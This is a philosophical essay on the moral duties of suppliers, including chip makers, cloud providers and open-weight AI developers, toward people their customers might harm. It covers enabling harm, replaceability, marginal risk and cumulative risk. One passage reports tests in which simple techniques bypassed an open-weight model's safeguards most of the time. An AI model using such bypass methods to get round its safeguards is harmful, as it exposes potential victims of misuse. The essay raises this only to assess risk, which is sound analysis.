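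Barry and Øverland think enablers must give up more than allowers because only enablers give rise to cost, since Leo would be safe if Nadia were not there to clear the tree. But Nadia also gives rise to cost when she does harm by emptying her own tank, so they need another reason for asking more of doers than of enablers. According to Woollard, it is that doers have more control over whether they give rise to cost. Nadia can be fairly sure she will never poison anyone with her own waste if she never pours it into the river, but whether she endangers anyone by clearing a fallen tree depends on what other people have spilled behind it.

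This argument works best for enablers who don't know about the threat. In the example, Nadia knows about the spill, so she can protect Leo just as surely by leaving the tree alone as by keeping her tank shut. Her lack of control over her neighbour seems irrelevant. This may be why participants in the 2014 experiments thought that a man who knowingly removed the rock owed nearly as much compensation as one who pushed the cart. Lack of control is also a weak defence for a supplier that has learned what a customer is planning.

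The order also compares roles rather than individuals, and Barry accepts that a very culpable bystander may have to bear more than an innocent or mildly negligent contributor. If Nadia ignores the spill because she wants Leo dead, she can't claim the lowest limit on what she must give up.

### Does the agent's role matter?

Rickless, who treats every removal of a barrier as allowing harm, would give Nadia the same limit for clearing the tree as for ignoring the spill. A supplier would then owe potential victims no more than any stranger who could protect them by making the same sacrifice. This is hard to accept, since Leo can reasonably ask why Nadia took away the one thing that was keeping him safe. But even if Rickless is right, if strangers must make modest sacrifices to prevent a death, then a supplier must refuse a dangerous sale whenever refusing would require only a modest sacrifice.

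Woollard accepts that enabling harm is harder to justify than standing by, but she disagrees with Barry and Øverland about how much harder. Suppose one runaway cart is heading for your leg and another is heading for a stranger, who is protected by a rock. You can save your leg by taking the rock, but the second cart will then kill the stranger. Barry and Øverland think it is plainly impermissible to take the rock. Woollard doesn't think this is plain at all. So philosophers who agree that enabling is harder to justify can still disagree about whether an enabler must give up a limb to save a life, though this disagreement matters less when the enabler would lose only a sale.

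Consequentialists reject the order. If it is worth £200,000 to spare someone a one in ten chance of death, they would say Nadia must pay up to £200,000 in every version of the story. That would lower the most she must pay to dispose of her own waste, but greatly raise the most she must pay to contain her neighbour's. Consequentialism therefore doesn't help a supplier that wants us to judge it as a mere bystander, because consequentialists demand far more of bystanders than most people do.

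The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good test, from Kamm, of whether a person's role in a harm matters. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, she could either turn the trolley or leave it alone, but surely she must leave it alone. Kamm also uses Rachels's pair of cases, in which Smith drowns his young cousin and Jones watches his drown. Kamm thinks that if killing the man responsible would bring the child back to life, it might be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If so, the two men differ in how much we may make them give up, even if they are equally wicked.

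Some critics object that a victim has no reason to care whether he is killed or allowed to die. Leo loses the same life and leaves behind the same family whether Nadia poisons him or fails to save him. He would be foolish to spend money on making sure that, if he dies, it is because she merely allowed it. The critics therefore ask why she should have to give up fifty times as much to avoid killing him as to save him. If she owes the duty to Leo, it ought to reflect something that he has reason to care about. It would be circular to reply that he cares about being wronged, because poisoning him wrongs him more only if the distinction already matters.

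A defender of the distinction can draw on Quinn's argument to reply that Leo has reason to care about who controls his body as well as how long he lives. Woollard adds that nothing would really belong to us if we always had to put it at other people's service.

This reply explains why Leo would want to live under rules that treat doing harm as worse, but a critic can answer that it justifies those rules only as a useful practice. That would still be enough for suppliers, who need rules they can follow. The reply also explains the duty not to poison Leo better than the duty not to clear the tree, because on Woollard's account removing a natural barrier doesn't intrude on Leo's body. The idea of giving rise to cost helps explain the second duty, since Leo has reason to wish that Nadia had never come near the river if she clears the tree, but not if she only ignores the spill.

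### The power company's share

An account of what enablers owe has to distinguish a chip maker from an AI company's other suppliers, such as its electricity provider, the firm that cleans its offices and the restaurant that feeds its engineers. If every contribution to a disaster counted, all of them would have to answer for what the company did. An account without this distinction would require either far too much of the restaurant or far too little of the chip maker.

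Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, discusses a driver who runs over a pedestrian. The accident would not have happened without the doctor who cured the driver of an illness, the neighbour who delayed her with a chat, or the boss who wanted the pedestrian at work early. But nobody thinks the doctor had a reason to leave the driver ill. Unruh suggests that the constraint against doing harm covers only harm that people could reasonably foresee or that follows directly from what they do. Someone who puts poison in a cup of tea, with good reason to think it is sugar, does harm directly. The harm that follows from the doctor's treatment is neither direct nor foreseeable.

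Being unable to foresee harm excuses the doctor, but it doesn't quite excuse the power company, which can be sure that some of its customers are criminals. As Unruh points out, we can foresee that harm will happen without foreseeing when or to whom. If all you know about a chemical is that it will turn poisonous one day, you have a strong reason not to tip it into a well, even though you can't name a victim.

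We also cannot ignore all chances below a certain size. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, imagine a button that gives you a small benefit but might kill someone. Suppose we decide to ignore any chance below one in a million, and the button's chance of killing is just below that. Then you learn that if the button kills, it will kill a million people rather than one. You should clearly reconsider pressing it. A limit on remote contributions must depend on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so it is hard to dismiss catastrophes merely because they are improbable.

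Specificity does more to distinguish the power company from the chip maker. Electricity is equally useful to a hospital, a bakery and a gang of hackers, so a supplier learns almost nothing about a buyer from an order for it. A supplier can learn much more from an order for a tool designed to break into computers. Refusing to sell a specialised product also hurts fewer innocent people, because fewer of them need it. If these are the reasons specificity matters, it is mainly a guide to how likely a sale is to cause harm and how much harm refusing would do. A supplier with better information can't use a product's general usefulness as an excuse. If the power company learns that a gang is attacking hospital computers from a particular building, it can't justify supplying that building on the grounds that electricity has many harmless uses.

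How much an enabler must give up also depends on how important its input is to the harm. Importance can't be the only test, because electricity is indispensable to every data centre, and the power company would then have to give up more than almost anyone else. Importance does rule out contributions that hardly help, such as painting the gang's front door. For other contributions, it affects how much good a refusal would do, which depends partly on whether the customer could get the same thing elsewhere.

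A supplier's part in a harm can be small and still be important. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry imagines Susan, one of many people who tip waste into a river and poison Sally. If it takes the waste of all 100 people to kill Sally, and Susan knows that the other 99 will tip theirs in, then Sally's life depends on Susan's hundredth of the poison. Susan is therefore not permitted to add it, even to save two other lives.

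We may sometimes impose even foreseeable risks. Drawing on Woollard's view of ownership, Unruh argues that if we could never risk harming anyone, we would have no real control over our own bodies and belongings. You may use a gas cooker although it might explode, because the risk is tiny and a ban on such things would severely restrict your life. Dropping stones from your balcony for fun is not permissible, since giving up that hobby would be a very small sacrifice. Supplying a city with electricity is much more like using the cooker. But a supplier whose product might contribute to thousands of deaths can't assume it has the same permission, which covers only risks that are small once we take the size of the harm into account.

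### Would a strict duty paralyse everyone?

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to paralysis, starting from how far the effects of everyday actions spread. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay some other drivers. One of them may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person will then be born, who will affect many others and change which children they have. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents involve a death. Over the centuries, your trip may therefore cause a great many deaths, and it will probably prevent about as many.

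Most non-consequentialists believe that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. If they're right, the deaths you prevent don't cancel out the deaths you cause. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice for a dollar. A low roll saves a stranger's life, and any other roll kills one. On the non-consequentialist view, you shouldn't roll them. If you stay at home and sit still, you merely allow whatever deaths result, so it seems you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is so absurd that it counts against the views that lead to it.

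You could use the intervening-agent argument again and say that most of these deaths aren't your doing because they result from the free choices of people not yet born, but the same argument would excuse selling arms to a dictatorship. MacAskill and Mogensen go further than Barry on such sales, concluding that the arms trader does harm in the morally relevant sense and doesn't merely enable it.

Unruh has a better reply, which is that everyday actions don't raise anyone's risk of harm. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall onto the traffic, she endangers drivers who were safe before. If she instead swaps a rock that is already there for an identical one, the new rock may fall at a different moment and hit a different car, but every driver faces the same risk as before. Unruh thinks that a trip to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks. For any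 future person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so the reason against it is too weak to require you to stay at home.

MacAskill and Mogensen object that an action can be wrong even if it raises nobody's overall risk. In a case they take from Kamm, a community considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over anyone in its way if stopping would cost more lives on board. The ambulance would improve everybody's chances of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that we should look at each harm separately instead of adding up the risks and benefits. A company that sells a product that causes one kind of cancer still does harm, even if the product prevents as many cases of another kind. The ambulance likewise exposes people to a new danger that the better medical care doesn't cancel.

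Unruh's answer to the ambulance case depends on how finely we divide harms into kinds, and it isn't obvious how finely we should. But her reply to the original argument is convincing, and it doesn't excuse suppliers. Unlike driving to the shops, which raises the risk for nobody, selling a weapon to a known murderer raises it for his likely victims. If Unruh is right about the cancers, the fact that a supplier's product saves as many lives elsewhere also doesn't by itself cancel the harm the supplier contributes to.

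According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, non-consequentialists who reject such replies must either stay paralysed, change some of their central moral beliefs, or join consequentialists in trying to improve the long-run future. MacAskill and Mogensen favour a very demanding duty to benefit future people. If they are right, everyone, not only AI suppliers, owes a great deal to future generations.

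### Refusing, screening, monitoring, warning and repairing

A limit on how much a supplier must give up doesn't settle how it should use that money and effort. Refusing the sale is the most obvious option, but it is often the most expensive and deprives honest customers as well as dangerous ones. Screening customers usually costs less and lets most sales go ahead, but it works only if the supplier can see or find out something that distinguishes dangerous customers from harmless ones.

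Monitoring after the sale can catch a customer who lied or changed his mind, but it requires a continuing connection with the customer and may intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Warning the authorities or the likely victims usually takes little effort, but it helps only if they can act on the warning. Repair means undoing the damage or compensating for it, and no payment can restore a life. A supplier can therefore rely on insurance to meet its duties only if money can put right the harms its product may cause.

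Unruh observes that reasonable precautions rarely require people to give up a risky activity altogether. A construction firm can provide safety equipment and pay into a fund for injured workers instead of refusing to build. The same reasoning would let a supplier choose the least burdensome combination of measures that makes the remaining risk acceptable. If no combination does, the supplier must refuse to supply the product, unless refusing would mean giving up more than the most its role can require.

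Barry also asks what people should do if they won't do what they ought to. A government that insists on fighting an unjust war should still avoid killing civilians, although this doesn't make the war just. Similarly, a shopkeeper who is determined to sell a knife to a man planning murder should at least warn the neighbour. The warning would make his conduct less bad without excusing the sale.

We should also judge precautions separately from their results. Unruh says that if two motorists speed equally dangerously and only one causes an accident, that motorist alone is liable for it, but had no stronger reason to slow down than the other. A supplier that sold recklessly and was lucky may owe nobody compensation, but its luck doesn't show that it was careful enough.

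Conversely, a supplier that was right to sell may still owe something. Suppose Susan would have lost her job if she had not tipped her waste into the river. Barry is unsure whether this would justify the dumping, but he thinks she would owe Sally compensation even if it did. Fairness requires all the polluters to share the bill, but if the others can't pay, Barry doubts that Susan could settle her debt by paying a tiny fraction of the bill. This matters to suppliers because the person who commits a massacre is often dead or penniless by the time his victims ask for compensation.

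### When there is still time to warn the victim

If a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and a man will drink from it in the afternoon, she can still warn him. If she doesn't, she allows her own earlier act to become a killing. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have used such cases to challenge the doctrine of doing and allowing, because her duty to warn him isn't clearly a duty not to do harm or a duty not to allow it.

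Suppose she has time either to warn the man or to save two strangers from drowning, but not both. It seems she must warn the man. A passer-by who knew about the poison would not have to put him ahead of the two strangers, so her duty is stronger than a bystander's. Now suppose two people are about to drink from the teapot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone trapped on the road. It seems she must not do it, even though her poison will then kill two people. Her duty to stop the harm she has started is therefore weaker than her duty not to kill someone now.

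In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh suggests that keeping silent is an unusual way of allowing harm, and that it is harder to justify than most because the woman created the threat herself. Unruh thinks this holds even if the woman is only 75% certain that the powder was arsenic and not sugar. Persson suspects that such a duty is self-indulgent, since it seems to make people care more about not doing harm themselves than about saving lives. Unruh answers that we may have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them at risk. This bases the duty on concern for the victim again, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Unruh also thinks the woman must warn the man if she hid the poison in the teapot to keep it from a murderer, and it is not clear that she wronged him by doing that.

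A supplier is more like the chemist who sold the woman the poison. If he learns what she has done with it, he too must warn the man. So must anyone else who finds out, since a phone call takes almost no effort. The chemist's role matters when the remedy requires a large sacrifice. Barry thinks that if you carelessly knock someone into a pool, you must make very large sacrifices to save them from drowning, but not if you merely failed to investigate the sounds of a struggle. On Barry and Øverland's ordering, the chemist falls between these two cases, so he must do more than a bystander to put things right, but less than the poisoner.

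Companies can't escape these duties by replacing their managers. Unruh argues that a government which funded coal-fired power stations would still be letting itself do harm if it ignored climate change fifty years later, even with different people in office. Her smaller example is a city council that bought faulty railway switches because they were cheap. If the council doesn't replace them, it lets its own earlier decision cause an accident, whereas a pressure group that never campaigns for new ones merely allows the accident to happen.

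A duty to stop a threat does not help the victim if the person who created the threat can no longer stop it. If the poisoner cut off her telephone this morning to avoid deciding whether to call, her inability to call this afternoon would be a poor excuse. A supplier that can choose whether to keep control of its product should therefore count the loss of control as a drawback of the sale.

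## If someone else would have supplied it anyway

Suppose the shopkeeper refuses to sell the knife, and the customer buys an identical one across the road. The neighbour still dies, and the shopkeeper has lost a sale. AI suppliers can often argue that refusing would make just as little difference. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that debating such restrictions had become largely pointless because freely available open-weight models had caught up.

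This is an appeal to replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have supplied the same thing had this supplier refused. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A supplier has a reason to refuse only if refusing would leave the potential victims better off.
2. If this supplier refused, someone else would supply the same thing.
3. The customer would then do the same harm.
4. So the supplier has no reason to refuse.

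The claim about reasons is moral, but the claims about the other supplier and the customer are predictions, and either may be wrong. The shop across the road may be closed, or its owner may ask awkward questions, and the customer may calm down before he finds another knife.

### Franz, George and the bandits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, devised by Frances Howard-Snyder, in which the predictions are certainly true. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The prisoner gains nothing if Franz refuses, yet nobody would say that Franz had no reason to refuse. Howard-Snyder adds that Franz's conduct is no less wrong because Hans was ready to step in.

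So the moral claim is false, at least for people who do harm directly. Bernard Williams's example of George, from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), is closer to a supplier's position. George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will go ahead without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with much more zeal.

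Williams thought a utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously take the job. He disagreed that this was obvious, though he did not insist that George must refuse. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and that George's convictions are more than one item in a calculation of results. This defence of integrity gives an engineer at a chip maker a reason to resign over a contract, but it applies less clearly to the company, which may not have convictions of this kind.

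George's substitute is also worse than he is, whereas Hans is exactly as bad as Franz. If George took the job and worked slowly, he might save lives, but if he worked as hard as his rival would have, he would help only his family. Suppliers who say "better us than our competitors" can likewise have a good point, but only if they do something their competitors would not, such as checking customers more carefully.

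Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates the excuse that someone else would have done it from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover attacked the second excuse with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. Every bowl holds 100 beans, so the villagers go just as hungry. No bandit has made a noticeable difference to any villager, but it would be absurd to conclude that they have stopped doing wrong. Glover was more sympathetic to the first excuse, since he judged acts largely by their consequences. He thought it sometimes succeeds, but only after we have counted side effects such as the example we set.

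### Does it excuse an enabler more than a doer?

On Barry and Øverland's theory, it seems to matter whether someone else would have supplied it anyway. They ask more of enablers than of bystanders because the victim would have been spared if the enabler had been absent, but not if a bystander had been. Suppose Sue removes the rock that would have stopped the cart from hitting Bill, but someone beside her would have removed it if she hadn't. Bill would have been no better off without Sue, so the theory seems to ask no more of her than of a bystander. If she instead pushes the cart into Bill, she does harm even if someone else was ready to push it.

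But Sue surely still owes Bill more than a bystander does. If he needs money for his hospital bills, he can reasonably ask her for it, and he has no similar claim on someone who only stood there. Barry and Øverland could reply that we should imagine that nobody had been prepared to take the rock, in which case Bill would have been safe. This preserves their verdict, but it makes Sue's duty depend on what a group of people were willing to do.

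Replaceability also matters only to a limited extent in accounts of complicity. For Kutz, a supplier that intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable even if another supplier would have taken its place. Lepora and Goodin consider how much the helper contributed, so on their account a substitute might reduce the supplier's share of responsibility without removing it.

Alabama's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1894. The brothers-in-law of a judge named Tally had set off to kill a man called Ross, and one of Ross's relatives sent a telegram to warn him. Tally sent the telegraph operator another message, the warning never reached Ross, and the brothers-in-law killed him. The court held that Tally's help made him an accomplice even if Ross would almost certainly have died without it, because it was enough that the help deprived Ross of a single chance of life. Tally was an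 enabler, since he removed a barrier and did not touch Ross, but unlike most suppliers he wanted the victim dead.

How much replaceability excuses an enabler seems to depend on what the enabler knows. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer he knows is about to kill a particular neighbour would be joining in that murder, and it is a poor excuse that another shop would have sold the knife. A shopkeeper who knows only that one in 50,000 of his knives will be used to kill someone has a different kind of reason for caution, which is the risk his sales add. If other shops would sell the same knives to the same people, he adds very little risk. Most AI suppliers know only the odds, so replaceability could matter a great deal in their case.

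### When several contributions are each enough

Hans never tortured the prisoner, but a supplier's substitutes have often already supplied the same thing. If five developers have each released a model that could guide an attack, and the attacker needs only one, the attack is overdetermined, meaning that any one of the models is enough for the harm and removing just one would not prevent it.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake in such cases to consider each act alone. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that nobody harmed him. Parfit held that an act which makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including everybody, he counted only the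 acts of the smallest group of people who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a passer-by.

All five developers belong to such a group, since the attacker would have had no model only if all five had held back. Parfit's principle fits less easily when the substitute has not acted. The prisoner would have lived only if both Franz and Hans had refused, yet it would be odd to say that Hans, who was at home reading, was one of his torturers.

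Barry and Øverland look for a reason that applies to each person separately. *Responding to Global Poverty* describes Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into the water, the lake rises and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him, so he would have died even if Tom had kept his waste at home.

In Barry and Øverland's view, a more detailed account of the death shows who contributed to it. If the 51 people tip their waste in one after another, the first 40 flood the island and the last 11 contribute nothing. If they all tip it in at once, every load helps to raise the water. Tom's reason to hold back is the chance that his load will be among those that drown Robinson. If the order were random, that chance would be 40 in 51, or about 78%. The reason becomes stronger as the chance rises and the harm gets worse, but Tom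 may still tip in his waste if he has to in order to save his own life.

Shelly Kagan offers a rival account based on the chance of making a difference. Imagine a shop that orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells. A customer who has no idea how many the shop will sell that day has about a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average each purchase kills one chicken. But suppose everyone knows that the shop will sell 67. Fifty chickens would still die if any one customer stayed away, and Kagan accepts that nobody then has a reason of this kind to stay away. Barry and Øverland can say that the first fifty customers do have a reason, because their purchases belong to the set that leads to the killing.

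*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) objects that this only moves the problem. On Barry and Øverland's account, the last 17 customers have no reason to hold back if they know they are last, and nobody has a reason if the shop sells only 24 chickens. Yet there always seems to be some reason not to buy factory-farmed meat or vote for an evil politician. Modest benefits will also too easily outweigh a small chance of belonging to the set. Finally, the paper asks why belonging to the set should matter at all if the victim dies anyway. Tom might at least make Robinson die a few minutes sooner, but Mary, who drives her large car around the desert for fun, may add too little to climate change for that to explain why she should stop.

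Some of these objections are less serious for AI suppliers. If an attacker chooses at random among six equally suitable models, each developer has a one-in-six chance of supplying the one he uses, and hardly any developer could know in advance that he would choose a different model. If the attack might kill thousands of people, a one-in-six chance is hard to outweigh. The last objection is harder to answer, because the victims are equally badly off whichever model the attacker picks. Whether a supplier belongs to the set that caused a harm seems a better guide to whether it should help repair the harm than to how strong its reason was to refuse beforehand.

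### Marginal risk

AI policy has its own version of the replaceability argument, based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to that already posed by other models and technologies. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said experts broadly agreed that this was the right way to judge the risks of making AI more open. The open-weight developer Z.ai endorses the test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework states that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them.

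The result depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that it could be compared with the world as it is or with a more restricted release of the same model. They also say an estimate should anticipate how defences will improve in response.

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. It also argues that such models may bring larger benefits. The estimate compares a world that has such models with one that has none and in which closed models have good safeguards. A legislator who could ban all such models would need that figure, but it doesn't measure the harm added by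 one more release. The fifth developer to release such a model could accept the estimate and still correctly say that its own model added only a small part of the total.

A closed model with working safeguards is also a poor substitute for an open one. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the general point does not depend on its figures. A developer cannot show that its open model adds nothing by pointing to an equally capable model that refuses to help criminals.

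### A formula for the added harm

A substitute may never appear, may appear later or may be available at once. If it is available at once and is just as dangerous, the supplier adds no harm. That leaves two terms:

**Added harm = (N × H) + (L × D)**

- N is the chance that no substitute ever appears.
- H is the whole harm we would expect from the product.
- L is the chance that a substitute appears later.
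- D is the harm we would expect during the delay.

Suppose misuse of a product would cause 200 deaths a year for five years, so that H is 1,000. The supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody else will ever offer the product, a 60% chance that somebody will after six months, and a 30% chance that somebody will the same day. Six months of misuse would cause 100 deaths. The supplier's decision therefore adds 10% of 1,000 plus 60% of 100, or 160 deaths on average, even though it can truthfully say that someone else would probably have supplied the product in the end.

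The delay term, D, is too high if criminals simply wait for the substitute and then attack as planned, because the delay then postpones deaths without preventing them. But if defenders use the time well, the delay also prevents deaths after the substitute arrives, making D too low. Fasano and colleagues report that during the restricted release of Mythos Preview, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A comparable open model arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The restriction could still have been worthwhile, even though Uren may have been right that such abilities would soon be everywhere.

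The formula also assumes the substitute would be no worse. If George's rival would build a deadlier weapon, George's refusal adds harm, and we should subtract the difference.

### How long is the delay?

For a company deciding whether to publish the weights of a leading closed model, the relevant delay is roughly how long open models take to catch up. Researchers measure this by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's score.

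The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity than in the most recent measure of general ability. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On a broader set of tests, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days (about three months) behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

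These figures depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests may be more reliable. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

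The table applies two of these gaps to the hypothetical product that would lead to 200 deaths a year for five years. Its last column assumes a 10% chance that no comparable open model ever appears and a 90% chance that one appears after the stated delay.

| Delay before a comparable open model appears | Deaths expected during the delay | Added deaths if one is certain to appear | Added deaths with a 10% chance that none appears |
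|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 months (Raschka, general ability) | 50 | 50 | 145 |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | 108 | 108 | 198 |

Even a small chance that no substitute will appear can matter more than the delay a refusal would cause, because without a substitute, refusing would prevent the whole harm. A supplier that is 90% sure of being replaced should therefore not treat replacement as certain. It should be able to name the likely substitute and say when it would arrive, and it should be suspicious of its own estimate, since it profits from a high one.

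If a developer already competes with other open models, its model should be compared with those. By Raschka's measure, Ergo scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for almost four weeks when Ergo's came out. So, at least in general ability, Ergo gave criminals little that they could not already download, however long it took to match the closed models.

### Ten small steps

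A supplier can pass the marginal-risk test every time and still help create a danger that nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will use AI to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Ten developers then release models, each slightly more capable than the last, and each release raises the existing risk by a fifth. A regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than a quarter, so it allows all ten.

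| Releases so far | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1,440 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 2,074 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 2,986 |
| 8 | 4.3% | 4,300 |
| 10 | 6.2% | 6,192 |

After ten releases, the risk is more than six times what it was at the beginning. The tenth release alone adds about 1,030 expected deaths a year, which is more than the entire original risk. Yet its developer can say that it raised the risk by only a fifth, just as the first one did, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a single company had made all ten, it would be using its earlier releases to excuse its later ones.

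The 2025 report said this was like boiling a frog by heating the water gradually, and suggested comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of tolerable risk. If the regulator had set a ceiling of 3% a year, the first six releases would have passed and the seventh would have failed. Tse and colleagues accept much of this reasoning, and say developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

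A fixed ceiling raises a problem of fairness. Once the first six developers have used up all the room, the seventh has to stop, even though its model adds no greater a proportion than each of theirs did. But shared limits commonly work this way. A fishing boat that arrives after the fleet has filled the year's quota must go home, even if its catch would have been small. Societies can also make room by improving their defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes the same models less dangerous.

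A test of marginal risk is even harder to use to restrain ten suppliers who are perfect substitutes for one another. If any one of them would be enough to cause 1,000 deaths, each adds no deaths, because the other nine would supply the product anyway, yet together the ten cause 1,000. Parfit's advice to consider what people do together seems right here, and a rule that covers all ten would save all 1,000 lives.

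### Can one supplier's restraint change what others do?

The calculation so far holds the other suppliers' behaviour fixed. But if one supplier refuses, some of the others may follow, and in the earlier example even a small influence on them would save many lives. If refusing raised the chance that no substitute ever appears from 10% to 15%, and lowered the chance that one appears the same day by the same amount, it would save another 50 lives on average.

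This is most credible when there are few suppliers, they can see what the others are doing, and each would rather stop but would lose business by stopping alone. Under those conditions, two village shops might both stop selling knives to teenagers, but one shop in a large city would be unlikely to get others to follow. A leading supplier may also affect what others can supply without persuading them. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), so if the leader restricts access to its best model, its imitators may take longer to catch up. If so, the recent gap between open and closed models partly reflects what the leaders chose to release, and a leader should not treat that gap as independent of its own decisions.

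GLM-5.3 is mixed evidence that restraint spreads. About four months after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This looks like a shorter version of what Anthropic did, but Z.ai may have had its own reasons. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai also presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Anthropic's restriction may therefore have given Z.ai a selling point as well as an example to copy.

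A supplier's restraint can also influence others in the wrong direction. When one supplier leaves a profitable market, the higher prices may attract another that would not otherwise have entered. And a supplier can't claim to be setting an example if its restraint is secret or its competitors are certain to ignore it.

If two suppliers each sell a dangerous product only because the other would, each is right about the other, but they could still stop together. Competition law may prevent them from agreeing to this privately, but they can ask for a law that binds them both. A supplier that would stop if its competitors did has good reason to support such a law. If it lobbies against the law while arguing that others would supply the product anyway, it is helping to keep those others free to do so.

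## Chip makers and cloud providers: selling compute and renting it

An AI developer can buy chips and run them in its own data centre, or rent time on chips that belong to a cloud provider. A dangerous model is equally dangerous either way, but chip makers and cloud providers may owe different things to the people a customer endangers, because they differ in how long they control the compute they supply and in what they can find out about the customer.

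### What a sale ends and a rental continues

If a chip maker learns a week after a sale that the buyer is using its chips to attack hospitals' computers, it can't take the chips back, whereas a cloud provider that learns the same thing about a customer can usually cut off access within minutes.

In Foot's scheme, this difference can change what kind of act the supplier performs. Foot counted sustaining a harmful sequence as a way of doing harm, but not enabling one. A provider that opens an account for a gang of hackers at most enables their attack. Once the attack is under way, though, it depends on machines that the provider keeps running. If the provider knows this and carries on, it seems to be knowingly sustaining the attack.

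The provider could object that it merely fails to prevent the attack, since the machines run automatically and its staff would have to step in to shut the gang out. The US Supreme Court took much the same view of Twitter. But the doctor who unplugs the patient's respirator seems only to stop helping the patient. If unplugging a machine can be a way of ceasing to help, leaving it plugged in can be a way of continuing to help. So a provider that leaves the gang's servers running is still helping the gang, even if its staff do nothing.

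It may still go too far to say that the provider attacks the hospitals, because the hackers can call off the attack at any moment, whereas a cart given a second shove just rolls where it is pushed. But the idea of sustaining does capture the fact that a provider in effect renews its decision for as long as the service runs. We should judge a chip maker's sale by what the company knew, or could have found out, at the time, but a provider can no longer plead ignorance once it learns the truth.

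A cloud provider can also correct its mistakes more easily. It can suspend an account for a day, investigate, and restore the service if the customer turns out to be honest. It can disable one service and leave the rest running, which matters if the customer also stores medical records there. A chip maker has to decide whether to sell before the buyer has used the chips, usually on weaker evidence, and it can't reverse the sale.

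### What each supplier can see

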